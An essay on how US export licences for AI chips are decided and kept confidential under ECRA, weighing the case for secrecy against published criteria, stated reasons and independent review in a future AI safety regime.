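# Secrecy in Export Licensing and the Transparency an AI Safety Regime Needs

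## How an export licence is decided and what is kept confidential

An export licence is a government's permission, usually with conditions, for one exporter to send a controlled item to a named recipient. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues these licences for civilian items that also have military uses, including advanced AI chips. Since 2022, companies such as Nvidia and AMD have needed BIS's permission to sell their strongest chips to buyers in China, and BIS later extended the requirement to other destinations. In June 2026, the government applied the same powers to AI models made by Anthropic, an American developer.

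The legal basis for export licensing is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The U.S. Code's *§ 4812. Authority of the President* contains its central requirement, that the President control exports of items under US jurisdiction. The Commerce Secretary does most of that work through BIS, which issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations are public, but BIS's individual decisions under them are mostly secret. This secrecy matters more if the same system is to serve as a safety regime for AI, meaning rules to prevent accidents and misuse by everyone who holds a dangerous technology, including American firms and allied buyers.

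### What anyone can read

An exporter can usually work out from public documents whether a chip needs a licence. The first is the Commerce Control List, the part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) that describes controlled items by their technical characteristics and gives each class a code. AI chips for data centres fall under 3A090, and computers built around them under 4A090. The list changes with policy. A rule of January 2025 added an entry for AI model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and a rule of November 2026 removed it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

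For chips, the characteristic that counts most is total processing performance, or TPP. The EAR define it as

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform at its theoretical peak. The bit length is the size of the numbers it works on, and including it stops a chip from scoring higher just because it works on shorter numbers. Nvidia's specifications for its H200 chip give about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, leaving out a shortcut that skips zeros. Chipmakers count one multiply-and-add as two operations, so MacTOPS is about 989.5, and TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or roughly 15,830. TPP is the same for 16-bit numbers, which are twice as long but which the chip processes at half the speed. The H200's TPP is close to the 16,000 per chip implied by a TechCrunch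 figure, repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), that 12 million TPP is about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

Whether a listed chip needs a licence depends on who will get it. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), until November 2026 exporters needed a licence to ship to about 40 countries, and to any company, wherever it operated, with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for buyers that have an American parent. An exporter now also needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered or with an ultimate parent in an embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP of computing. BIS (2026) announced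 that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written this rule, so even published policy does not always come from the agency that applies it.

The Entity List, also public, names foreign parties that the government reasonably believes to be involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy, or at significant risk of becoming so. Exports to them need a licence. BIS added 465 parties in fiscal year 2023, according to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates agencies for Congress.

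The EAR also tell the applicant in what spirit BIS will read an application. Under a "presumption of denial" BIS starts from refusal, and the applicant has to give it a reason to move. Under "case-by-case" review there is no default answer. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule of January 2026, moved some chips for China and Macau from the first policy to the second, on conditions. The main ones are these:

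- The chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and is already on sale in the United States.
- The sale will not delay any American customer's order or take foundry capacity away from chips for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau stay at or below half of what the company ships to customers for use in the United States.
- The buyer screens its own customers and keeps unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and the applicant lists remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.
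- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment before it leaves the country.

The H200 passes the first condition easily. AMD's MI325X only just passes, at about 20,900, calculated the same way from AMD's specifications. The rule names both chips as examples, so BIS probably set the limit with them in mind. Nvidia's newer B200, at roughly 36,000, remains subject to the presumption of denial.

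These conditions decide only which review policy applies, although they look much like published criteria. They still have a practical effect, as BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the starting point. For an applicant that meets every condition, BIS and the other agencies "will determine, on a case-by-case basis, whether to approve or deny". The rule sets no further test for that step, so a company that meets the conditions may still have little idea what would get its application approved.

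### One application, from filing to decision

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 50,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company. It files an application with the certifications above and the supporting data. Under *Part 750*, the chapter of the EAR on processing, the processing period begins at registration, when BIS enters the application in its electronic system. If the application has gaps that BIS cannot resolve with Nvidia, BIS sends it back.

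BIS then has nine days to check that the company has classified the chip correctly and to ask for anything missing. It may decide the case at this point, but it normally refers applications for sensitive items to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, each of which may review any application. The agencies have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. An agency that recommends denial must give BIS its reasons and cite the statute and regulation it relies on. If an agency sends no recommendation in time, the EAR treat it as having no objection.

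When the agencies disagree, the case climbs a ladder of committees, each with its own deadline.

| Stage | Who acts | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | Defense, State, Energy | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, alone | 14 | 53 |
| Time to escalate | Any agency that disagrees | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 69 |
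| Time to escalate | Head of a dissenting agency | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote | 11 | 85 |
| Time to appeal to the President | Head of a dissenting agency | 5 | 90 |

The steps add up to exactly 90 days, the overall deadline for BIS to resolve the application or for the case to go to the President. Each step up needs a more senior official to sign. A request to the Advisory Committee must come from a Senate-confirmed official, and a request to the Review Board, which the Commerce Secretary chairs, must come from the head of an agency. Each request must again cite a legal basis. The applicant may give information in person at an open session of the Operating Committee, but only agencies can escalate a case and see the recommendations.

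A decision can take longer than 90 days because the clock stops while BIS waits for the applicant to answer questions or accept proposed conditions. It can also stop while officials check the buyer on site or the State Department seeks assurances from the buyer's government. Part 750 sets no deadline for the President. Congress stated its view in ECRA that BIS should generally finish within 30 days.

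According to GAO's audit, BIS processed 37,943 applications in fiscal year 2023, 53 percent more than in 2013, while the number of positions in its licensing branch went from 217 in 2013 to 218 in 2024. The audit also found that the reviewing agencies often lack relevant information. BIS works mainly in an unclassified system, refers cases to the agencies through a classified one, and keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a separate classified site that only a few staff at Defense and Energy can open. Energy officials said they sometimes did not know such a report existed. Some agency officials admitted to recommending denial simply to trigger the dispute process, because BIS shares more information there.

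A second finding is harder to blame on bad software. Defense officials told GAO of seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases, saying the conditions repeated assurances the exporter had already given or concerned items and uses outside the deal. That may well be right in each case. But Defense, which has a seat on the committee and access to the classified system, found out only because its staff came across the old licences while looking for precedents for new applications. An outsider has no comparable way to find out. BIS said that it had agreed in 2023 to stop the practice and escalate such disputes, and Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation that it consult the agencies before removing conditions.

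In the end, BIS approves the application, denies it or returns it without action. Before denying an application, BIS notifies the applicant that it intends to deny it. A licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, caps the quantity and dollar value, and generally runs for four years. Conditions may restrict what the buyer does with the chips, and the exporter must pass these conditions on to the buyer in writing. BIS may also revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice.

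The agencies can also cut a request down. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, drawing on records a House committee released, reports that Alibaba sought roughly 950,000 chips and got approval for 75,000, while Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they asked for. The January conditions contain no rule for dividing chips among Chinese buyers. BIS may have had intelligence about Alibaba or thought the number too high, but an outsider can't tell from the published policy.

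### What the confidentiality clause covers

Without the committee's release, even the numbers for Alibaba would have stayed secret. The reason is a clause that Congress enacted as section 1761(h) of ECRA and that now stands in the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*. The clause begins with a limit on secrecy: the government may withhold information obtained under the Act only as far as a statute permits. It then makes an exception that takes in nearly everything of interest. Information that anyone submits or that the government obtains in connection with a licence application, a reporting duty, an enforcement activity or "other operations" under the Act "shall be withheld from public disclosure". The clause lists examples:

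- the application and the licence itself
- requests for a classification or an advisory opinion, and BIS's answers
- licence determinations "and information pertaining thereto"
- evidence from investigations
- information obtained or provided under international agreements

The clause protects both the company's commercial details (who is buying, how many, and at what price) and the government's own decision. Conditions, agency recommendations, and reasons are all at least plausibly information "pertaining" to a determination. The clause exempts all of this from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the statute under which anyone may request US government records.

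The clause also does not require BIS to show that publication would hurt the exporter or help an adversary. The protection has no expiry date, so a licence for a chip that is no longer sold stays confidential. The exception is when the Commerce Secretary decides that release is in the national interest, but the clause does not define the national interest or oblige the Secretary to consider the question. It does not forbid applicants to discuss their own licences, and much of what the public knows about chip licensing comes from companies that had to inform their investors.

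The clause does not authorise withholding anything from Congress or GAO. BIS must give licensing information to the chair or the senior minority-party member of a committee with jurisdiction if either asks for it, so the majority cannot block a request. Neither the committee nor any member may disclose information that a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. GAO's staff may pass such information only to Congress. Large releases are rare, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) announced one in November 2026, covering requests for 3.4 million AI chips for China and approvals of more than 879,000, and called it the most detailed in the Act's history.

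ECRA also requires some openness towards applicants. The U.S. Code's *§ 4815. Licensing* requires a procedure that decides quickly, "with transparency to applicants" on the status of an application and the reason for any denial. People who describe export licensing as a black box tend to leave this duty out. Congress did not extend it to the public, competitors or the foreign buyer, unless the buyer is the applicant. The duty to give reasons also covers only denials, so an exporter that receives an approval with crippling conditions, or for 8 percent of what its customer wanted, has no clear claim under this wording to an explanation.

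ECRA directs the Commerce Secretary to keep the public "appropriately apprised" of changes in policy, regulations and procedures, but how those policies are applied to a particular company is secret by default.

### Letters to single companies, and exports that never leave the country

That division has exceptions, because some licence requirements begin as a letter rather than a public rule. Under ECRA, the government can tell persons that they need a licence "either individually by specific notice" or through a regulation. The trade calls such a notice an "is informed" letter, after the wording of the EAR, which applies the requirement once BIS has informed the party. The letter names an item, a use or a recipient and binds the company it is sent to. BIS does not have to publish the letter, which can take effect the same day.

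BIS used this power at the start of the AI chip controls. On 26 August 2022, the US government informed Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip with roughly the A100's performance or better. The government's stated concern was military use. The public learned of the requirement five days later from Nvidia's filing with the securities regulator, and AMD disclosed a similar requirement for its MI250. On 7 October, six weeks after the first letter, BIS published a rule with general thresholds for all exporters. The letter had served as a stopgap. ECRA explicitly allows for this use in its section on emerging technologies, which lists "informing a person that a license is required" as an example of an interim control.

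The second episode fits that description less well. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay under the published limits. Its TPP is about 2,370, well below the 4,800 at which the control list covers a chip of any size. On 9 April 2025 the government informed Nvidia by letter that the H20 still needed a licence for China, as did any other Nvidia chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The published thresholds for processors were based on TPP and TPP per unit of chip area, so the letter contained a test that Nvidia could not have found in the published rules. Nvidia told investors to expect charges of up to $5.5 billion. No general rule followed in the next weeks, and in July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the same chip.

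The 2025 letter can reasonably be defended. Memory bandwidth is very important for running AI models, and a company that designs a product to sit just below a threshold should expect that the government may move it. Publishing a proposal first would also have given buyers months to stockpile. But the government imposed the requirement one firm at a time, and outsiders learned its terms from the firm's own account. Newer parts of the rules now include the same power. Under the November 2026 rule on data centres, BIS may impose a licence requirement by informing a party that particular items pose an unacceptable risk of diversion, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

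Export controls also apply inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there, the EAR treat the release as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". An American chip designer that shows controlled design files to a Chinese engineer in its California office may need a licence. Permanent residents and people with refugee status do not count as foreign for this purpose. ECRA supports this rule by directing the President to prohibit unauthorised technology transfers "to foreign persons in the United States or outside the United States".

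The deemed export rules are the part of export law that comes closest to governing how a domestic AI developer runs its own offices, but they are triggered by the nationality of the person receiving the technology. Giving the same files to a careless American employee, or to an American customer who means to misuse them, raises no licensing question. Safety rules based on the deemed export rules would have to add a different trigger.

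### Criteria, reasons and review

The argument over whether this licensing process suits AI safety is essentially about three protections that an affected company might expect. One is that the criteria for approval are published in advance. The January 2026 rule sets criteria for entry to case-by-case review but not for the decision that follows, and an "is informed" letter can add a requirement that a company could not have anticipated from any published test.

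The next is a statement of reasons, which explains the decision to the affected party or to the public. In export licensing, an agency that recommends denial already has to record its reasons internally. The applicant is entitled to some account of a denial, but the public is not.

The last is independent review, in which a body that did not make the decision re-examines it and can overturn it. The committees in the table re-examine BIS's work, sometimes seriously, but their member agencies took part in the decision, and a company cannot start the process. A company may appeal a final denial within the Commerce Department, but ECRA exempts most of BIS's work from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which normally lets people challenge an agency's decision in court.

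## The case for keeping decisions confidential

People who defend this secrecy think licensing would work worse without it. The Commerce Department has argued for it in court since the 1980s, and judges have largely agreed. The defence rests on six arguments:

- Exporters will disclose their customers and prices only if these stay private.
- A stated reason can expose the intelligence source behind it.
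- A buyer that knows the test can arrange to pass it.
- Quiet decisions leave room for diplomacy.
- Urgent risks need fast action.
- Several agencies and Congress already check the decisions for abuse.

All six arguments were developed for sales to foreign buyers that the government had reason to distrust. An AI safety regime would also apply to allied data centres and American developers, and some of the arguments are much weaker in those cases.

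### What exporters fear from disclosure

In its press release *Commerce Department Welcomes Court Decision on Export Data Confidentiality* (2003), BIS said it protects the information in licence applications so that exporters will be forthcoming. Kenneth Juster, who then ran BIS, added that publication could help countries or terrorists trying to build weapons of mass destruction, and could hurt American companies' competitiveness. Exporters could also rely on the application forms, each of which stated at the time that the law prohibited unauthorised disclosure, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Times Publishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce* (2001). In that case, the federal appeals court refused two Florida newspapers the names of companies with licences to sell to Cuba.

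In the Ninth Circuit case *Lessner v. United States Department of Commerce* (1987), a man had asked which companies held licences to export to the Soviet Union. The government argued that a competitor could combine even these names with other available information to work out a company's commercial position. The court thought this was a more likely reason for the confidentiality rule than the government's other suggestion, that Congress wanted to protect exporters from harassment by people who disliked their customers. FOIA already exempted trade secrets, but relying on that exemption would have meant arguing over documents case by case, and Congress preferred a clear rule. Such a rule helps exporters a great deal because they know before they apply that their information is safe.

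In 1979 Dan Quayle, then a congressman, proposed releasing the type of goods, destination, end use and quantity six months after each licence, while keeping names and prices private. The House chose a more secretive amendment. In an ordinary market, Quayle's version would have addressed most of the worry about competitors. It would protect sellers of AI chips less, because so few companies sell the most advanced ones that a record of 50,000 going to China would nearly identify the seller.

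Exporters' lawyers also worry about disclosure to Congress. A law of August 2025 requires BIS to report certain licence applications to two committees each year. Although the report is exempt from public release, Luciano Racco of the law firm Foley Hoag warned in Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* that companies named in it could face investigations. He said a lawsuit over a leak would come too late, because "the damage at that point has already been done from a reputational standpoint". He would tell clients to weigh this before applying, and he expected BIS to take longer over the applications it had to report. Morrison Foerster also thought BIS might become more cautious about approving them. Both firms made these forecasts before the first report was due, but the exposure is real. The House committee's official release in November 2026 put Chinese buyers' names and quantities in the press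 without any leak.

Exporters want their own business information kept private, though, and they complain when the government is secretive about policy. In 2025, BIS planned to cut most public sessions of its technical advisory committees, where companies advise it on the rules, to 15 minutes, and Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* (2025) reported the industry's objections. Exporters' views therefore support keeping prices confidential much more than they support keeping licensing criteria confidential.

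### Sources, evasion and diplomacy

If an informant tells an American intelligence agency that a Chinese cloud company will pass its chips to a military laboratory, and BIS gives that as its reason for refusing a licence, the company will start looking for the informant. Even a vague reason may help the company work out what Washington knows, because it can see which of its deals fail and roughly why. The same concern limits what officials tell each other. The U.S. Code requires them to share enforcement information only as far as this is consistent with protecting sources and methods. According to the Ninth Circuit, Senator Orrin Hatch, who proposed the wording that became the 1979 confidentiality clause, told the Senate that licence applications contained sensitive national security information and were also what exporters most wanted to keep from competitors.

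The evasion argument is that publishing rules helps companies get around them. Nvidia, for example, designed the H20 to stay under published limits. If BIS can apply a test that nobody outside the agency has seen, or add one by letter, chip designers have no fixed limit to design around. Buyers can also adapt to published rules. If a company knows that BIS refuses firms above a certain share of military ownership, it can sell shares until it falls just below that level. How often publication helps evaders is an empirical question that the H20 alone doesn't settle.

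Confidentiality also helps diplomacy. A government that refuses a licence in private can later change its mind without seeming to back down, and the buyer's government does not have to respond to a public refusal. The State Department takes a similar view of arms sales. Its rules, which appear alongside the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.21 Disclosure of information* (2024), call licensing decisions a "highly discretionary" part of foreign affairs and exclude them from review under the Administrative Procedure Act.

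Arms licensing is in one respect less secret than chip licensing. Under the arms statute, as described in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the State Department may not withhold the names of the countries, or the types and quantities of arms, for which it issues licenses unless the President determines that release would be contrary to the national interest. If diplomacy over missiles can work with that much disclosure, it is hard to see why diplomacy over chips needs a blanket rule of secrecy.

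### Speed, and the checks inside government

An "is informed" letter, like the one Nvidia received in 2022, binds a company much sooner than a general rule could. According to a lawyer in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023), the government increasingly uses these letters to act on emerging technologies before it issues formal rules. If an AI model were found to help people make a biological weapon, few people would want the government to spend two months collecting public comments before acting.

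But an agency can act quickly and still publish its reasons a month later. Secrecy hasn't kept licensing quick, either. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still Discussing Replacement for AI Diffusion, Seeing Lengthy Licensing Times* (2025), a member of one of BIS's industry advisory committees said the process had "basically ground to a halt" over six months. Sudden action also has drawbacks. Timura and Toussaint (2026) recount in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that a 2025 rule on affiliates of restricted companies took effect on one day's notice. It was hardest on small and medium firms without sophisticated compliance programmes, and the government later suspended it.

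Defenders of confidentiality say that the agencies' successive levels of committees and Congress's access to the files guard against abuse. Congress endorsed the interagency procedures in ECRA, stating its view that licensing should stay consistent with the 1995 executive order on them. Many of the people who check BIS's work can read the intelligence, so the government gets a second opinion without public disclosure.

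Iraq is an awkward case for this argument. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a non-profit group that tracks the spread of weapons, found that the Commerce Department had licensed millions of dollars' worth of civilian goods with military uses to Iraqi developers of nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and missiles. The group reports in *Keeping Strong Export Controls on Iraq Sales* that it worked with Congress to force the records out, which increased pressure for tighter controls. A defender of confidentiality can fairly say that Congress did its job, but the department had already granted the licences, and by the group's account it took an outside campaign to get the records.

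### What the courts have accepted

The same group later lost the leading case on public access. In July 1999 it asked for records of all decided applications since January 1995 to export such goods to China, India, Israel, Pakistan or Russia, including each agency's recommendation. The Commerce Department supplied only totals. FOIA lets an agency withhold what another statute specifically protects, but the export statute of the time had expired in 1994, and the President was keeping its rules in force by emergency order. Two of the three D.C. Circuit judges in *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. United States Department of Commerce* (2003) held that Congress had meant the secrecy to continue through such gaps. Judge Randolph dissented, saying the majority had treated the legislative history of an expired statute as good law. A coalition of exporters had filed a brief supporting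 the government.

All three judges agreed that a confidentiality clause would protect the records while it was in force. Randolph's objection therefore doesn't apply to ECRA, which has no expiry date and cites the FOIA exemption by section number. ECRA also protects more than the clause Congress passed in 1979, which covered information about licence applications. ECRA's 2018 clause extends to reporting, enforcement and "other operations", which comes close to a blanket exemption. The Commerce Department had asked for one in 1977, covering everything that companies submitted under the export statute, but a House committee declined.

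*Wisconsin Project* is good authority that Congress may make licensing data secret. It is much weaker evidence that secrecy is wise, because the majority asked whether Congress had seen a danger in publication and did not examine whether publishing these particular records would hurt anyone.

The central case on deference to the decision itself is the Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base that serviced nuclear-armed submarines. The Navy denied him a security clearance because of convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, earlier convictions he had not disclosed, and past drinking problems. It then dismissed him, and he appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees. The Court held that the Board could not re-examine the Navy's judgement on the clearance. Granting a clearance means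 predicting what a person will do, and the Court considered it "not reasonably possible for an outside nonexpert body to review the substance" of such a prediction or to decide how much risk is acceptable.

A licensing officer makes a similar prediction about what a buyer will do with its chips, so the reasoning applies naturally to licensing, but it has limits. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a memorandum for the Law Library of Congress, argued that the case depended on what Congress had authorised the Board to do. The Court said judges hold back "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". An appeals-court opinion on FindLaw extends *Egan* to other employment decisions that rest on similar security predictions, but applying it to a licence to sell a commercial product would go further.

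Before the Navy decided, it told Egan its grounds and let him answer them. *Egan* therefore gives defenders of secrecy support for keeping judges out of the final weighing of risk, but little support for an agency that won't tell the affected party what the risk is.

### An adversary's firm, an allied data centre and a domestic developer

Three example buyers are a Chinese cloud company, a data centre in an allied country, and an American AI developer that needs a permit under some future safety regime.

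| Argument for secrecy | Adversary's firm | Allied data centre | Domestic developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candour of applicants | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Intelligence sources | Holds | Holds if BIS suspects diversion | Seldom applies |
| Evasion of known tests | Holds | Weaker | Weaker |
| Room for diplomacy | Holds | Holds in part | Mostly falls away |
| Speed | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Existing checks | Holds fairly well | Weaker | Weaker |

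Candour and speed matter for all three. An American developer has customers, prices and designs to protect, just as a chipmaker does, and a dangerous model is as urgent a problem at home as abroad. But both arguments justify less secrecy than ECRA's clause allows, because a regulator can redact prices and delay publication.

Whether evasion is a problem depends on what the test measures. Export tests often use proxies such as computing power or ownership, and a hostile buyer can meet these without changing its plans. A safety test can check directly for something the regulator wants, such as secure storage for model weights. A data centre that installs secure storage only to pass the test still becomes safer. Some gaming would remain, because a developer that knew the exact questions in a test of its model could train the model to answer them without removing the underlying danger. The regulator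 therefore has a reason to keep the questions secret, but it can still tell the developer what standard it has to meet.

When a domestic developer is refused, the reason will usually lie in its own model or security, so explaining the refusal reveals little. The refusal also need not involve a foreign government. The case for confidentiality is mixed for allies, because an allied government may prefer a quiet refusal to a public one but still want to know why its data centre can't have the chips.

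Existing checks are weaker because they mostly guard against leniency. As Export Compliance Daily noted, Congress passed the 2025 law out of concern that BIS was approving too many exports of advanced technology to China. Such oversight does little for an American company that BIS has wrongly denied a license. The reviewing agencies could take the company's side, but none is responsible for representing it.

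Defenders reply that technology can also reach an adversary through allied and domestic buyers. An allied data centre can rent computing to a Chinese company without shipping a single chip, and a thief can copy model weights from a developer in California. BIS guidance of July 2024 describes several kinds of letters that BIS uses to warn companies and universities about parties that may divert goods but are not on its public lists. If BIS has intelligence that an allied buyer is a front, its reasons need the same protection as they would if the buyer were Chinese.

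The reply doesn't work as a general rule, though. Almost any company could be a conduit, so if that possibility were enough, BIS would never owe anyone a reason. The reply carries weight when there is evidence against a particular buyer, but even then BIS has shared its suspicions with some outsiders. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks* (2024) reports that BIS had sent companies a list of nearly 700 foreign suppliers, many of them already in a database that BIS recommended to exporters. A spokesperson declined to say why BIS hadn't published the list. The list went to the companies selling the goods, so a supplier that BIS had included by mistake might never have learned of it or had a chance to answer.

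## The case for published criteria, reasons and independent review

Secrecy does little to weaken an export denial. When BIS refuses to let 50,000 H200s go to a Chinese cloud company, the exporter keeps the chips whatever the buyer thinks or does, so the refusal works even if the buyer never learns the reason.

A safety rule mostly binds people who will keep the dangerous item. An American developer that has trained a model still has the weights on its servers after a regulator refuses permission to release it. The regulator wants the developer to take precautions, such as encrypting the weights or adding filters. The developer can do that only if it knows the standard and, after a refusal, which part it failed. If it has to guess, it may fix the wrong thing and keep using the faulty model internally.

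This difference is one of degree, since some export licences also put conditions on the buyer's conduct. But the exporter has to pass those conditions on to the buyer, who could hardly follow them otherwise.

### Rules that people can follow

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller made a general version of this argument in *The Morality of Law* (1964), through the story of Rex, an inept king who fails to make law in eight ways. Rex decides every issue ad hoc, or he makes rules and keeps them from the people they bind. Other rules are retroactive, unintelligible, contradictory or impossible to obey. He changes rules too often for anyone to follow, and he does not administer them as announced. Fuller thought that a system which failed badly enough in any one of these ways would not be law at all. According to Harmon's *Declaring Law* (2025), he saw law as a reciprocal enterprise between lawgiver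 and governed.

Some of Rex's failures resemble problems in export licensing. BIS's case-by-case review is close to deciding ad hoc. Its January 2025 control on model weights was hard to plan around. In May, just before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule containing the control. The H20 letter is a less clear example. Fuller required at least that the affected party have access to the rule, and Nvidia did get a letter, but only after it had designed the chip.

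Rex's last failure, the gap between announced and actual rules, shows why published criteria aren't enough by themselves. If an agency publishes a test but keeps its decisions secret, outsiders can't tell whether it applies the test. A statement of reasons shows which test the agency used, and an independent reviewer can overturn a decision that departed from the published test.

Fuller's main critic, H. L. A. Hart, held that a rule counts as law if it passes whatever test its legal system uses to recognise law. Pomona College's *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2024) gives the example of a bill that Congress passes and the President signs. On Hart's view, an "is informed" letter that ECRA authorises is valid law. Hart also objected that Fuller had described how to make rules effective, not how to make them moral. The case for a transparent safety regime holds even if Hart was right on both points,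 because a regulator needs effective rules to prevent accidents.

### A developer refused a licence

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away liberty or property without due process of law. The leading case on how much process this requires is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge was receiving disability benefits when a state agency wrote that it thought his disability had ended. The letter gave reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back as the agency believed. The agency stopped his benefits anyway, and he sued, arguing that it had to give him a hearing first.

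The Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure would produce a wrong decision, and how much extra safeguards would help
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

Eldridge lost because the Court thought that he probably needed his benefits less than a welfare recipient would, that medical reports were a reliable basis for the decision, and that a hearing in every case would be expensive. But the procedure it upheld was generous by the standards of export licensing. Before the benefits stopped, the agency had to summarise its evidence, give its reasons, open its file to the claimant's representative and let the claimant respond. Afterwards, the claimant could have a full hearing and go to court.

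Suppose a future safety regulator refuses an American developer a licence to release a model. The developer's private interest is large, and its loss would be hard to reverse. Eldridge would have received back payments if he had won, but a developer whose model is wrongly held back for a year is left with an outdated product. But the Court also gave weight to financial need, and a large AI company is far from destitute.

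The risk of error is the developer's strongest argument. The Court trusted the disability process because it usually relied on "routine, standard, and unbiased medical reports". Tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon are much less settled, and the results depend on how the testers prompt the model and which safeguards they leave on. If the regulator tested a version without the filters the developer planned to ship, the developer would notice when it read the regulator's reasons. An exchange of documents would be enough to correct this kind of mistake. The Court thought written evidence suited medical questions, and it probably suits technical ones too.

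The government has a strong interest in stopping a dangerous release, but *Mathews* allows an agency to act first and hold the full hearing later. The administrative cost would be small because there would be few cases. The disability programme in *Mathews* paid about 3.7 million people in 1974, while Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected only a few companies to be able to train frontier models, and only once or twice a year.

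Applied this way, the three factors favour giving the developer reasons, a chance to answer and a later review. They don't require a hearing before the refusal, and they give the public no right to read the reasons.

A bigger obstacle to using *Mathews* in court is that due process covers only "liberty" and "property". The government had accepted that Eldridge's benefits were property because a statute created his interest in them. A company applying for a licence that an agency may grant or refuse as it likes probably has no comparable claim. This has the awkward result that the Constitution requires less explanation when a statute says less about who should get a licence. If Congress wrote criteria that bound the agency, an applicant that met them would have a much better argument for receiving reasons and independent review.

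A company that already holds a licence is in a stronger position. The Supreme Court has ruled that a state must hold some kind of hearing before revoking a driver's licence. A developer ordered to withdraw a model already on sale could make a similar argument, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic makes that situation less hypothetical. For a first-time applicant, though, *Mathews* is more useful as a guide for Congress in designing a regime than as grounds for a lawsuit.

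### Learning from failures, and treating competitors alike

Published findings also help companies that were not involved in the original case. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, British investigators put a Comet fuselage in a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly until the metal cracked. Their public findings on metal fatigue helped rival manufacturers avoid the same weakness. The US National Transportation Safety Board also publishes the conclusions of its crash investigations. If a safety regulator found that a common way of storing model weights was easy to break into, every developer that used it would need to know, but under a clause like ECRA's the finding could stay in one company's file.

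The comparison with aviation is imperfect because most air crashes are accidents. A report on how someone stole a model's weights could teach the next thief. The regulator would have to delay the report until developers had fixed the problem, or publish the lesson without the method.

Aviation offers an answer to the worry that companies will stop being candid. Congress bars litigants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages. It also forbids the Board to release cockpit audio, though the Board publishes relevant parts of the transcripts. These rules give airlines and pilots some protection while still letting the Board publish its findings.

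Favouritism is a greater danger in a domestic regime, because the regulator's decisions affect direct competitors. If one developer's approval is delayed by a few months, its customers could move to another. If a regulator cut one American developer's request and granted its rival's in full, as BIS did with Alibaba and Tencent, the losing company would suspect, with some reason, that the winner had better connections. President Trump told reporters in August 2025 that he had first asked Nvidia for 20 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China in return for approval, and had settled for 15 percent, a figure that no published rule had set.

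Requiring reasons and independent review would make favouritism harder. An official who reached different results for two competitors on the same facts would have to explain why, and a reviewer could compare the two files. These requirements wouldn't eliminate favouritism, since a determined official can write a plausible explanation for a corrupt decision.

Allied governments have a similar interest in consistency. Belfield argues that states will want assurance that others aren't undercutting them with weaker safety standards. If Washington refuses chips to an allied data centre under a secret standard, the ally can't adopt that standard at home or check whether American companies meet it. It may reasonably suspect that the refusal was meant to protect an American competitor.

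### A separate regulator, and the secrets it would keep

These arguments also favour giving the job to a civilian regulator outside BIS. The Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split it up in 1974, largely because critics thought the two jobs conflicted, and gave the regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). BIS has a comparable problem, because it belongs to a department whose mission includes promoting American commerce. Its officers also specialise in judging what foreign buyers will do with goods, which is different from judging whether a developer has tested its model properly. A new agency could hire for that work, and Congress could place it under the APA from the start.

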